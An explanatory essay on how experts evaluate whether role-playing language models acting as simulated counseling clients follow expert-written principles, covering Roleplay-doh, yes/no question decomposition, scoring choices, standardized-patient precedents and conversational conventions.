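# How experts judge whether a role-playing language model follows expert-written principles

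## Simulated clients, principles and what it means to follow them

A simulated client is a language model that plays a person seeking help, most often in a typed conversation with a counselor or therapist. In medical settings the usual term is simulated patient. Trainee counselors practice on simulated clients before they meet real ones, and developers of AI therapists use them to test how their systems respond to someone in distress. Without further guidance, the models tend to play oddly agreeable and articulate clients. Counselors and clinicians therefore write rules for the role, and other experts judge from the replies whether the model followed the rules.

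A rater who calls a reply "good" may mean any of several things, and studies often report these meanings together. This makes judging whether a model follows its principles harder than checking items off a list.

### How a prompt produces a client

A language model continues text by computing a probability for each possible next fragment of a word, picking one, and repeating until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The prompt, which is the text the model receives as input, is usually what turns a general-purpose model into a particular client. It contains a description of the person, instructions on how that person talks, and the conversation so far. After each message from the counselor, the software sends the model an updated prompt and gets back the client's next turn. For example, in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari,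 Huang and colleagues (2026) gave their models a patient profile, the ten most recent messages, and a running summary that the software updated every four clinician turns.

Small choices in the prompt can affect whether a model stays in character. In *Roleplay-doh*, a study of a tool that counselors use to build their own practice clients, Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) first told GPT-4 to be the patient, but it sometimes answered as an AI assistant. This is a failure of role consistency, which means staying the same character throughout, without contradicting the description or turning into an assistant. They then asked GPT-4 to write the patient's next line in a transcript instead.

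A subtler problem is that a model given the client's whole life story in its prompt tends to reveal it all at once to anyone who asks. In *PatientAct*, Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) attach a trust threshold to each item of the client's history, so that the client can mention trouble getting out of bed early on but reveals a childhood rejection only after the therapist has earned some trust. They argue that with overly cooperative clients, trainees never meet realistic resistance and AI therapists get better scores than they deserve.

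The second kind of damage can be very large. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI counselors on simulated clients built from 83 profiles of real smokers. In motivational interviewing, the counselor draws out the client's own reasons for change, but the researchers told one of the three to persuade and confront instead. With an ordinary simulated client, this deliberately bad counselor still got a commitment to change in 89% of conversations, compared with 94% and 100% for the two competent ones. The researchers then used a stricter client that released information in stages and refused when the counselor broke the method's rules. The bad counselor's rate fell to 0%, and the other two got 23% and 99%.

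Some of that spread comes from the experiment's design. The stricter client has the rules of motivational interviewing built into it, and the counselor that scored 99% received signals about the client's internal state. The experiment therefore can't show which client is closer to a real smoker, but it does show that whether a test detects a terrible counselor can depend on the choice of client.

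*TherapyGym* (2026) defends using a simulator on the grounds that testing on real patients would raise problems of consent and risk, and would repeatedly expose people to poor systems. Developers are therefore likely to keep using simulated clients, so someone has to check how those clients behave.

### Principles and dialogue conventions

A principle is a rule in ordinary language, written or approved by an expert, for how the simulated client should behave and sometimes when. One principle from the Roleplay-doh study is "Respond to encouraging words with hesitation, doubting their significance." The expert who wrote a client's principles is its creator, and an expert who judges a client someone else created is a third-party rater.

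The principle in the example applies only when the counselor has said something encouraging. If the counselor has just asked about sleep, there are no encouraging words to doubt, so the principle does not apply. A principle's applicability is whether its condition holds at a given point in the conversation. Principle adherence is the degree to which a reply obeys the principles that apply. Other principles have no such condition. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-Bench*, worked with ten psychologists to write principles for 500 simulated clients, about five for each and at most 22. One principle, for a child client, is to use "concise and direct language" and give little detail, which applies throughout the conversation.

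The coverage of a list of principles is the share of relevant behavior it addresses. No list is complete, and some of what it omits is so ordinary that an expert would not think to mention it. A dialogue convention is a norm that makes a reply acceptable as the next turn, whether or not any principle states it. In the Roleplay-doh pilot, GPT-4 opened a reply with "Hi" in the middle of a conversation, which was plainly wrong even though it broke no principle.

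### Four questions about one reply

Experts can ask at least two questions about a reply, whether it follows the listed principles and whether it works as the next turn in the conversation. It is easy to bring in two more without noticing, whether the reply is realistic, meaning that it resembles how actual clients behave, and whether it is useful for training.

Dana is an invented client, a night nurse who has slept badly for months. Her creator has written two principles: doubt any encouragement, and keep replies short. Twenty minutes into a session, the counselor tells her that getting through those months took real strength.

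If the model answers, "Hi! I don't know, it doesn't feel like strength," the reply follows both principles because it is short and doubts the praise, but people don't say hello twenty minutes into a conversation. "Thanks, I needed to hear that" is a good next turn that plenty of real people would say, but it breaks the principle about encouragement. "I doubt the significance of your positive remark" follows both principles and answers the counselor, but a tired nurse is unlikely to talk like that. "Maybe. I don't know" follows both principles, fits the conversation, and is something a real Dana might well say. But if she answers like this for half an hour, whatever the counselor tries, a beginner has very little to respond to.

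Raters run into these conflicts in practice. Louie, Nandi and colleagues had expert counselors rank several candidate replies to the same message, once for following the principles and once overall. One counselor explained an overall choice by saying the reply had come third on principles but "feels like the most realistic response in this scenario." The counselor ranked this reply differently the second time because the two rankings measured different things.

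A reply can also fit the previous turn too well to be realistic. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues fed the clinician's lines from 21 recorded interviews to ten models and compared the answers with those that human actors had given. They used software that turns sentences into lists of numbers to score how close each answer was in meaning to the question before it. On one measure, the actors averaged 0.597 and the models ranged from 0.665 to 0.730; a second measure showed the same pattern. People drift off the question a little, and the models did this less than the actors. The actors also averaged 12.9 words per turn. Two models came close to that, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 41.3 words and the much older Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7. All ten models produced fewer interjections and hesitations than the actors. Because the comparison is with actors, not patients, it is only indirect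 evidence about realism. Still, a rater who asked only whether each answer suited its question would have missed these differences.

Usefulness for training is the hardest of the four to judge from a transcript. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counselors practice on simulated clients whose principles came from experts. The novices rated the clients' authenticity between 6.1 and 6.3 out of 7 on average, but those who practiced without feedback on their replies became less empathetic over the 75-minute session, by about half a standard deviation.

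The researchers attribute the results to the clients' instructions. The clients resisted suggestions, so the novices made fewer of them, which is good. But the clients reacted the same way to empathetic and cold remarks, so the novices weren't rewarded for empathy. The last client was also less forthcoming than the others, which may have led the novices to ask more questions and show less warmth. One participant doubted that the resistance was realistic, because the client seemed stuck "in a loop" of polite refusal, while most real people would call the suggestion a good idea just to end the subject. A client can therefore follow its instruction to resist advice and seem authentic to most users, but still seem unrealistic to at least one and teach novices partly the wrong lesson.

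Learners' satisfaction also can't be used as a measure of usefulness. In *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient*, Yanagita and Uehara (2026) had 48 medical students interview both a GPT-4o patient and a physician playing the same cases. The students were about equally satisfied with both, but specialists rated their interviewing higher with the physician (23.9 points against 22.7). The GPT-4o patient was text only, which may explain the gap. The trial did not measure what the students had learned.

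### Scoring actors against a script

Medical schools met the same problem earlier with human actors. In the 1960s, Howard Barrows began using standardized patients, who are actors that learn a case and play it the same way each time (Gonullu, Dogan and colleagues, 2023, *A study on the standard setting, validity, and reliability*). When several actors share one case in an examination, a candidate's mark may depend on which actor they get, so examiners have a reason to check the actors too.

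Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, did this for an examination of 142 foreign-trained doctors in Alberta. They chose four of its ten stations, each a room with one case: a man with chest pain, a woman with an acute abdomen, a daughter worried about her father's memory, and a teenager asking for contraceptive pills. Four actors played each case, sixteen in all. The researchers recorded each actor six times, at the beginning, middle and end of the morning and afternoon sessions.

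Two physicians watched the recordings and answered a set of questions for each station, which the researchers had written from the actors' guidelines. They judged, for example, whether the man with chest pain sounded anxious about a heart attack and whether the woman screamed when the examiner released the pressure on her abdomen. The possible answers were "yes", "yes, but" and "not done". Where the two physicians disagreed, a third reviewed the item and the most common answer stood. Rater agreement was high, with 85% of answers matching and a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.89. Cohen's kappa corrects for matches by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

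Baig and colleagues put the accuracy of the portrayals between 42% and 89%, highest for the chest pain and lowest for the worried daughter. The actors differed from one another in their facial expressions but mostly not in what they said.

The set-up deserves more trust than those percentages. For the worried daughter, five of the nine items record whether the actor volunteered information that, under the script, the actor was supposed to hold back. The totals count volunteering it as accurate portrayal and give no credit for withholding it, so an actor who played the case perfectly could have scored on only four of the nine items. If withholding counts as correct instead, and every entry not marked "yes" on those five items means the actor withheld the information, the four actors in the same table score between 87% and 96%, close to the 93% found in an earlier study by Tamblyn and colleagues.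 A yes-or-no checklist needs to specify the correct answer to each item, and these totals were apparently calculated without that.

A later trial, described in *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study* (Elias, Shields and colleagues, 2017), sent actors unannounced into clinics as patients with lung cancer to test whether a patient's race affects how doctors treat pain. If an actor drifted from the role, a resulting difference in treatment could have been mistaken for an effect of race. The actors therefore got 50 hours of training and had to maintain at least 90% fidelity on a scale that covered the facts of the case, tone of voice, emotion and signs of pain. Trainers listened to recordings of the first fifteen visits, each within two business days, and of every third visit after that. The 90% is a target from the trial's protocol, not a measurement of how well the actors did.

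Research on human actors also offers a precedent for keeping the questions separate. Pritchard, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *Physiotherapy students can be educated to portray realistic patient roles in simulation*, scored students who played patients on ten items, five for accuracy against the written role and five for the quality of the performance, with a separate total for each. The scale of Gonullu and colleagues instead combines realistic acting, answers that suit the questions and helpful feedback to the student into one score out of 45. There is a statistical case for combining them, since the items rose and fell together when medical students filled them in. But items that move together across a pool of trained actors can still diverge in a language model, which may be fluent in every reply and wrong about the case.

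### When a model replaces the actor

In rehearsal, a trainer can tell an actor to be a little less cheerful and rely on the actor's knowledge of people for the rest. A simulated client is usually corrected by adding another sentence to the prompt, and the only way to learn whether it worked is to run the conversation again. Face and posture, which gave Baig's actors the most trouble, are absent from a typed conversation, so raters can judge only the words.

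The same prompt and question can also produce a reply that follows a principle in one run and a reply that breaks it in the next, because the model's choice of words depends partly on chance. *VeriSim* (2026) describes adherence to a patient's record as "probabilistic" when only the prompt enforces it. For example, a model instructed to play someone with memory loss may invent a timeline that contradicts the record. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues found that temperature made almost no difference to how closely the models' answers matched the actors' in meaning, but that result is an average, in which a single broken rule may not show up. One good conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a simulated client will behave. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports three independent runs for every combination of chatbot, simulated user and purpose.

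Simulated conversations are at least easy to repeat. Baig's physicians had 96 recordings to watch from the main site, six for each of sixteen actors. In August 2026 the evaluation group Transluce reported simulating more than 50,000 conversations, with over a million messages in total, between users in a mental health crisis and 77 variants of AI models. That is too many for a panel of clinicians to read, so researchers can give experts a sample or use an LLM judge, a language model that does the rating in place of a person. Either way, they first have to turn what the expert meant by a principle into a question that another rater can answer.

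## From an expert's feedback to questions a rater can answer

Counselors know how clients behave, but few have practice writing instructions for a language model. In Roleplay-doh, they react to a simulated client in their own words, and a model drafts principles from those reactions. A second step turns each principle into yes/no questions about a reply. The counselor's meaning can shift at either step, and a rater who sees only the final questions cannot notice the shift.

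### How a remark becomes a rule

Louie and colleagues first asked six counselors from an online support platform to create a "realistic" client. The task confused the counselors because real clients behave in many different ways. In later sessions, each expert instead recreated a challenging client from their past, which gave them a particular person to compare the model with.

The expert describes the client and then chats with GPT-4 in that role. After any reply, the expert can leave a "kudos" (what was good about it), a "critique" (what was wrong) or a "rewrite" (a better reply). A model turns the feedback into a general principle, and the software adds it to the client's prompt. GPT-3.5 converts kudos and critiques well enough, but rewrites go to GPT-4 because the model has to infer from two replies what the expert wanted changed. The expert can also rewind the last reply and generate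 a new one to see if the principle worked.

Louie and colleagues gave the converting model one worked example, which uses the same scene for critique, praise and rewrite. A client who has been losing sleep feels that they are failing a lot of people, and the helper tells them they are a great, capable and energetic person. In one version, the client thanks the helper and feels a lot better. The sample critique is that the client agrees too quickly and that cheering a patient up "does not immediately work." In another version, the client answers, "I don't know.... Am I really?" and the sample praise is for the self-doubt. For a rewrite, the model gets both answers and must first describe how they differ. All three kinds of feedback lead to the same principle, that the client should respond to encouraging words "with hesitancy, doubting the significance of that positive perspective."

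This principle is stricter than the critique behind it. The critique was about a client who responded to encouragement "immediately", which allows for encouragement working later in the session. The principle has no time limit, so a model that follows it will still doubt all encouragement at the end of the session, and a rater could record that as perfect adherence.

Turning feedback into a principle can also add a condition. Louie and colleagues wanted principles to specify what should happen and when, and six of the seven sample principles in their overview of themes begin with "When". Fourteen of the 25 clients in their main study had a principle about being concise or not sharing too much. The sample principle for this theme applies only when the client is discussing personal struggles, rather than throughout the conversation. Clients do this for most of a counseling session, but a rater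 still has to decide whether the condition is met for each reply.

In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) had already used kudos, critiques and rewrites to let people customize ordinary chatbots, such as a vacation planner. They began by collecting 79 principles from eight professionals at a technology company. Some were unconditional, like "Act grumpy all the time." Whether the others applied depended on the conversation so far, the user's latest message, or what the chatbot was about to do. The principle about encouraging words depends on the latest message, so a rater can usually tell whether it applies by reading the message just before the response.

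ConstitutionMaker shows three candidate replies at every turn. Roleplay-doh shows one, because Louie and colleagues reasoned that a counselor can tell when a reply is unlike a real client's without seeing others. Showing only one may lead counselors to write fewer principles. The 14 people who tested ConstitutionMaker wrote 6.8 principles per chatbot with the full tool, and 4.4 with a version that had neither the extra replies nor the feedback buttons. With the plain version, they mostly wrote rules when the chatbot had gone wrong, and one said, "Sometimes, I don't know what I'm missing." The test can't separate the effect of the extra replies from that of the buttons. Also, a counselor who remembers a real client probably needs alternatives less than someone designing a vacation planner does.

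Some of the principles from that test would be hard to rate. "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" is so vague that almost any reply could pass, though its writer wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals. A principle about asking for the user's budget was so narrow that the chatbot stopped asking about anything else. Another participant demanded at least ten recommendations and later exactly one, and the chatbot alternated between the two.

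### Checking 276 replies

Louie and colleagues then checked how well GPT-4 followed expert-written principles when the prompt simply listed them. They picked four clients from the pilot, aiming for variety in the scenarios and principles. Four co-authors each held one conversation with each client, producing 16 conversations and 276 replies. One co-author scored each reply from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely") for how well it followed the principles and suited the dialogue. Fifty-five replies (20%) scored 3 or lower, which the researchers counted as unsatisfactory.

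I'd be wrong to read this as a failure rate.

 

A single score covers both the principles and the dialogue, so a 2 may mean a broken rule or a stray "Hi". Only one person scored each reply, so we can't know whether a second rater would have agreed. The raters also designed the tool. They argue that judging whether a reply follows a written rule takes no counseling expertise. That is plausible for a rule about short sentences, but less so for one about hesitancy. Even if the 276 replies were independent, the margin of error would run from about 15% to 25%, and it is wider than that because the replies all come from four clients.

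When GPT-4 played a client with many principles, or with one principle that combined several demands, it followed some and dropped others. Some replies broke no principle but were awkward at that point in the conversation. GPT-4 also applied principles when their conditions weren't met. For example, a client with the principle about encouraging words was hesitant even when nobody had said anything encouraging.

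A single principle can contain several requirements. Under the first principle for one of the pilot clients, the client speaks in one to three sentences, sometimes incomplete or ungrammatical, but may go on for longer when explaining something or telling a story. The longer replies tend to be self-critical, and the self-criticism has to be direct, so the client believes rather than suspects that other people dislike them. Later principles cover the client's past, sentence rhythm, ellipses and text abbreviations.

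### Splitting principles into questions

To repair such replies, Louie and colleagues built a procedure that calls GPT-4 twice after it has drafted a reply. In the first call, the model rewrites the principles as yes/no questions. It splits a principle with several parts into several questions, so "respond in short sentences and avoid using terms like 'anxious'" becomes one question about sentence length and one about vocabulary. It words every question so that Yes is the desirable answer. The model may also add up to four criteria, two general and two aimed at faults in this draft, to catch awkwardness that no principle covers.

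In the second call, the model answers each question with Yes, No or N/A and justifies its answers. If any answer is No, it writes a new reply that should pass every question.

When a principle applies only under a certain condition, the question includes that condition. The principle about encouraging words becomes something like "Did the client receive encouraging words? If so, does the reply doubt them?" Suppose the counselor tells Dana, the invented night nurse, that getting through those months took real strength. If Dana replies "Thanks, I needed to hear that," the answer is No, and the model might replace her reply with "Maybe. I don't know." If the counselor has only asked what time she went to bed, the answer is N/A.

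The instructions make an exception for principles that have a condition, which the model is not supposed to split any further. For example, one creator's principle was that a client expressing overwhelm and doubt should give limited information and be skeptical that seeking help will work. This stays a single question with two demands, so a reply that is brief but trusting gets a No that doesn't show which demand it failed. Splitting therefore helps least with principles that are both compound and conditional, two of the difficulties from the pilot.

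Later systems follow the same outline but differ in how much they check. For CARE-Bench, Wang and colleagues used nearly the same prompts, but their system keeps revising a reply until it meets every applicable principle. They also required two psychologists to agree that a simulation was good enough before work on that client's principles ended. PatientHub, a software library of simulated clients, includes a reimplementation called *RoleplayDoh* that picks one principle at random each turn and checks the draft against only that one. If there are five principles and a draft breaks one, the software has a one-in-five chance of checking the broken one.

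A rewrite doesn't always fix the fault, either. Counselors who compared versions of Roleplay-doh preferred the full procedure to plain GPT-4 more often than the reverse, but results from newer models are a reason for caution about self-correction in general. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had three models check and revise their own answers to prompts with several constraints. The share of answers that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. The models checked their answers in a single general pass, without a list of separate questions, and the constraints were things like word counts, so the result applies only loosely to simulated clients.

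### When the condition is absent

Without the N/A answer, a model checking whether Dana doubted the encouragement might answer No when there was none, and then rewrite a good reply to make her hesitant. But N/A also hides an error that Louie and colleagues had found in their pilot. If Dana is hesitant for no reason, the question about encouraging words still gets N/A, and the reply isn't penalized. The principle's own question can't catch this problem, though one of the added criteria might.

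*Learning When Skills Work* (2026), a study of AI agents, has a score that does count this error. For each pair of a condition and a behavior, a case is correct if the agent performs the behavior when the condition holds and withholds it when the condition doesn't. The triggering accuracy is the share of correct cases. Applied to the principle about encouraging words, the two methods give different results in the last two rows:

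| Counselor's message | Client's reply | Yes/No/N/A | Triggering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Doubts it | Yes | Correct |
| Encouraging | Accepts it | No | Incorrect |
| Not encouraging | Hesitant anyway | N/A | Incorrect |
| Not encouraging | Not hesitant | N/A | Correct |

Which method is right depends on what the expert meant. "Doubt encouraging words" doesn't literally forbid Dana from doubting other things, and as a worn-out nurse she may well answer a question about bedtime with "I don't know, does it matter?" Triggering accuracy treats "if" as "if and only if", which suits a client who hesitates only in response to praise but would penalize one who hesitates about everything. A rater can only guess which kind of client the expert had in mind, unless the expert adds a sentence to clarify.

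Over-application is still worth measuring in current models. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to answer as if a constraint applied even after the researchers had removed it. Those constraints were unstated prerequisites in questions, not written rules for a role, so the result only hints that a simulated client built on these models might apply its principles where they don't fit.

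It also helps to judge whether the condition was met separately from whether the character behaved as the principle describes. In *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), human annotators divided instructions that depend on a condition into a selection step and an execution step. For Dana, a rater would first decide whether the counselor's message was encouraging, and then whether Dana doubted it. If two raters disagree about her reply to "It makes sense that you're tired," their answers to the first question will show whether they disagree about Dana's behavior or about what counts as encouragement.

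### One reply, several scores

Suppose Dana's principles produce five questions, and the answers for one reply are Yes, Yes, No, N/A and N/A. The simplest score is the share of applicable questions answered Yes, here 2 of 3, or 67%. A strict score requires a Yes to every applicable question, so the reply fails. If the software counts N/A as a pass, the score is 4 of 5, or 80%. A rater who can only choose Yes or No might answer No to the last two questions, which would make the score 2 of 5, or 40%.

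Counting N/A as a pass distorts scores the most when a principle's condition is rarely met. If the counselor encourages Dana in two of 20 turns and she gratefully accepts both times, she has broken the principle at every opportunity. She scores 0 of 2 if the N/A answers are excluded, but 18 of 20 if they count as passes.

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines the share passed for a whole set of instructions as the number of requirements the model met divided by the total number of requirements. This pooling gives more weight to replies with more requirements. If one reply has a single applicable question and fails it, while another has four and passes them all, the pooled score is 4 of 5, or 80%. Averaging the two replies' own scores, 0% and 100%, gives 50%.

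Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, set out the strict score next to the share passed. Each instruction gets a 1 if the model followed it and a 0 if it didn't:

- Share passed = the sum of all the 1s and 0s, divided by how many there are.
- Strict score = the 1s and 0s within each reply multiplied together, then averaged over all replies.

A single 0 makes the product 0. Their instructions always apply, so their scoring needs no rule for N/A. With conditional principles, some replies will have no applicable questions. The share passed is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, while the strict score counts the reply as a pass because nothing failed. An evaluator has to decide whether to include these replies in the total.

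The choice of score can change which model looks better. Harada and colleagues found that their models ranked in the same order on both scores, but Vasileva, testing 15 newer models, did not. Llama 3.1 405B met slightly more individual constraints than Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.4% against 42.1%) but did much worse on the strict score (12.4% against 39.4%). Gemini's failures were concentrated in some answers, leaving many others flawless, while Llama's were spread across most of its answers. A trainer might reasonably prefer either a simulated client that fails like Gemini, breaking nearly every principle in some replies, or one that fails like Llama, with a small fault in most replies.

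Strict scores also fall quickly as the list of principles grows. If a client has five principles that all apply, and the model follows each one 95% of the time independently of the others, it follows all five in 77% of replies (0.95⁵). With 22 principles, the longest list in CARE-Bench, the figure is 32%. Even with five, the model has roughly a 1% chance of following every principle for 17 replies, about the average length of a pilot conversation. To follow all five in 95% of replies, it would have to follow each one 99% of the time.

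A model that follows most constraints can therefore still get a low strict score. In *AGENTIF* (2025), a test with about 12 constraints per instruction, the best model perfectly followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. A model that followed each of 12 constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, would perfectly follow 28% of instructions.

Independence means that breaking one rule doesn't make the model more likely to break another, which is only roughly true. Vasileva measured how often pairs of rules were broken together, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always broken together), and found an average of 0.067. The strongest connections were between rules that depend on the same feature. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule about sentence count. Dana's creator would see the same pattern if two of Dana's principles were about keeping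 replies short.

Multiplying averages from a mixed group of models would still be a mistake. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models met each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time, but 41% to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. Most of the gap probably comes from combining very different models, since a few strong ones can produce most of the answers that meet all eight.

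Some rules are also hard to follow together. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested 231 pairs of instructions and set aside the 15 that were logically impossible to combine. About 12% of the rest failed together far more often than expected from their individual failure rates, although the reported confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't contain that figure. A simulated client with one principle about short replies and another about vivid detail seems likely to have the same problem. The 77% is best treated as a baseline, and a score well below it suggests that some of the principles conflict.

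### What splitting can lose

Yes/no questions seem to help raters agree. Qin and colleagues had three experts judge five models' answers to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with separate questions. The researchers used each set of ratings to work out which of two models had done better on each instruction. Agreement among the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.53 with the questions and 0.28 with the overall scores. Some of the gain may come from the order, since the experts always gave the overall scores first and had already read the answers when they reached the questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, describes a similar improvement by Mallinar and colleagues, who replaced rating scales with yes/no checks and kept only the most relevant ones for each query.

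A Yes or No answer has no degrees. Under the rules of Qin and colleagues, any deviation is a No. If the instruction is to write ten one-sentence reviews, the answer is No whether one review has two sentences or all ten do. Vasileva keeps a second score for near misses, so an answer with 48 words where the prompt required 50 fails but still gets about 0.96. Hesitancy is harder to count than words. "Maybe. I don't know" and "You're lying, and you know it" both express doubt about the counselor's praise, so both get a Yes, though Dana's creator would probably accept only the first. The survey also describes SedarEval, which has separate items for adding and deducting points. A rater using a similar scheme could give points for Dana's doubt and deduct some for hostility.

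Splitting can also cut a rule off from its exceptions. The pilot client speaks in one to three sentences but may speak longer when telling a story. If one question is only whether the reply has at most three sentences, a long, self-critical story fails, even though the expert specifically allowed it.

Principles can also conflict with each other. In PatientHub's file of Roleplay-doh principles, one entry has three rules for talking about personal struggles: leave out unnecessary details, give an honest and detailed account, and offer more detailed and specific examples. An expert who reads them together might conclude that the client should raise few subjects but describe them vividly. As separate questions they conflict, and because PatientHub picks one at random, a reply can count as too long on one turn and too thin on the next. A simple count also weights every question equally, even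 if the expert cares far more about one than another.

Some principles can't be judged from one reply. In CARE-Bench, one client should at first refute suggestions stubbornly and "later reveal inner helplessness and emotional fluctuations." A refusal in the second minute clearly fits, but one in the fortieth may be a failure, depending on when "later" begins, so the question needs to cover the whole conversation. Petridis and colleagues had noticed the same problem with a game chatbot that was supposed to put obstacles in the player's way and not let them succeed on the first attempt. The chatbot needs several turns to fulfill such a principle, so a rater needs to see several turns to judge it.

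### Feedback that changed nothing

Most of the 25 experts in the main study found it easy to turn their thoughts into principles, rating this 6.1 out of 7 on average. Of the 123 principles, 11.4%, or about 14, needed manual editing. Some of the other 109 may also have differed from what the experts had in mind, because someone with a client to finish may accept a principle that is only close. One expert found it hard to frame feedback "in an overarching way" when the complaint was about a specific part of one reply.

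The more troublesome failure was feedback that had no visible effect. One expert said that the client "didn't always follow it," and that the tool kept producing principles too similar to earlier feedback. The expert repeated the feedback because the client's replies weren't changing. The tool was built to turn each comment into a new principle, and it did poorly with comments that refined an earlier one. Experts also can't easily tell whether a principle was badly worded or the model ignored a good one. The two problems need different fixes, and a low adherence score doesn't distinguish between them either.

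Repeated principles can also distort the score. Suppose Dana's creator complains three times that she accepts praise, and the tool adds three nearly identical principles. One grateful reply now fails three questions. If it follows two other principles, it passes 2 of 5 questions, but it would have passed 2 of 3 with a single principle about praise. Louie and colleagues suggest having a model help merge overlapping principles, which would need to happen before scoring.

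## Dialogue conventions as a second set of criteria

In the Roleplay-doh pilot, a simulated client said "Hi, A. Yes that's exactly what I mean" in the middle of a conversation. The greeting is out of place, but it would pass every question derived from that client's principles, so a rater needs a second set of criteria to catch it.

Louie and colleagues counted such replies as awkward, and most people would agree. It is harder to turn "awkward" into a question that different raters will answer the same way, because someone has to identify the convention that the "Hi" broke. Philosophers and sociologists have described these conventions in detail, though they were writing about everyday talk rather than therapy.

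### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people in a conversation usually share some purpose, and that each expects the other to contribute what the purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and grouped more specific rules, or maxims, under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
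- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

He illustrated quantity with the example of mending a car. If you need four screws, you expect your helper to hand you four, not two or six.

Some maxims suit simulated clients better than others. A rater can check quantity and relation against the counselor's last message. Quality is harder to check because a client like Dana, the night nurse, is invented, so a rater can only check whether her answer agrees with her description and with what she said earlier. Manner fits worst because some clients are supposed to be a little unclear. One pilot client had a principle to speak in short, incomplete sentences, and nine of the 25 clients in the main study had principles that made them less self-aware or more disorganized.

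Grice himself had doubts about his maxims. He thought the rule against saying too much was disputable, since extra information may only waste time. He found it "exceedingly difficult" to explain what relevance means when people can legitimately change the subject. He had also written the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information efficiently, which he called too narrow. In counseling, for example, a client who gives all the facts at once may be the least realistic.

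### Paired turns

Conversation analysts work from recordings of natural talk. *Opening up Closings*, by the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks, describes adjacency pairs, which are two consecutive turns by different speakers in which the first calls for a second of a matching type. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or refusal. Once the first speaker has recognizably produced the first half, they should stop and the other speaker should supply the second.

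Schegloff called this dependence "conditional relevance" in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*. After a question, an answer is due, and people notice if it doesn't come. They attribute the silence to the person who was asked, and the asker may hear it as anger or brusqueness.

The convention of paired turns explains what is wrong with the client's mid-conversation "Hi" better than Grice's maxims do. Greetings come in pairs that open conversations, but this one doesn't answer a greeting and has no reason to start a new pair. A rater could call it irrelevant or disorderly under the maxims, but it is also brief and perfectly clear.

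The conventions can be turned into questions about Dana's replies:

| Convention | Question for the rater | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Does the reply contain about as much information as the counselor's message calls for? | Asked when she went to bed, Dana recounts her whole career |
| Quality | Does it agree with her description and what she has already said? | After describing months of bad nights, she says she sleeps fine |
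| Relation | Does it connect with the subject under discussion? | Asked about her sleep, she describes a colleague's wedding |
| Manner | Could the counselor tell what she means? | "It was the other one, before that thing" |
| Paired turns | If the counselor asked a question or made an offer, does she respond to it? | Offered a sleep diary, she goes on describing her shift |
| Greetings | If the conversation is already under way, does she avoid greeting the counselor again? | "Hi! Yes, I'm exhausted" |

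Raters can usually judge paired turns from the counselor's last message, but they may have to read back forty turns to find a contradiction.

### What counselors expect of a client

The table would suit almost any conversation, but the two people in a counseling session have different roles. If the counselor mentions having had a long day and Dana answers, "That sounds hard. How have you been coping?", her reply is relevant, clear and kind, but she has taken the counselor's role. Louie and colleagues saw a similar failure of role consistency when GPT-4 answered as an AI assistant.

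A client can also do the counselor's work. Sabour and colleagues list several signs of an artificial client, such as repeating the therapist's techniques back, being unrealistically articulate about one's own psychology, or developing an action plan within a single session. A rater could be asked, "Does the client leave the counseling to the counselor?" A client who asks for advice would still pass, since Sabour and colleagues' system, PatientAct, includes this among ordinary client behaviors.

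The lines that suit a client also change during the session. "What could I do differently?" may fit near the end but seem strange in the second minute. Louie and colleagues sorted their experts' principles by three stages taken from a 2021 paper by Siyang Liu and colleagues. The counselor identifies the problem in the exploration stage, offers empathy and understanding in the comforting stage, and looks for solutions with the client in the action stage. Fourteen of the 25 clients had principles about being skeptical of help at first, which belong to exploration. Twelve had principles about seeking solutions and gaining insight over time, which belong to action.

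Not every session reaches the action stage. Sabour and colleagues told the AI therapist in their experiments not to suggest action plans, because it was meeting each client for the first time.

These professional norms are less universal than the rule about greetings. Three clients in the Roleplay-doh study had principles against looking for solutions. The sample principle for the opposite theme is to "propose actionable steps for improvement," which is very close to the action plan that Sabour and colleagues treat as a warning sign. When an expert has deliberately asked for such behavior, it seems right for the principle to override the norm, because otherwise a rater would penalize the client for doing what its creator wanted.

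### Trust levels and forms of resistance

Counselors also expect clients to disclose gradually, but "gradually" is too vague to rate. PatientAct instead keeps a trust score for each client between 1.0 and 4.0, with seven levels that Sabour and colleagues took from a study of 212 real counseling sessions. At 1.0 the client refuses to engage, at 2.0 the client gives short, hesitant answers, at 3.0 the client explores subjects when invited, and at 4.0 the client discusses core issues openly.

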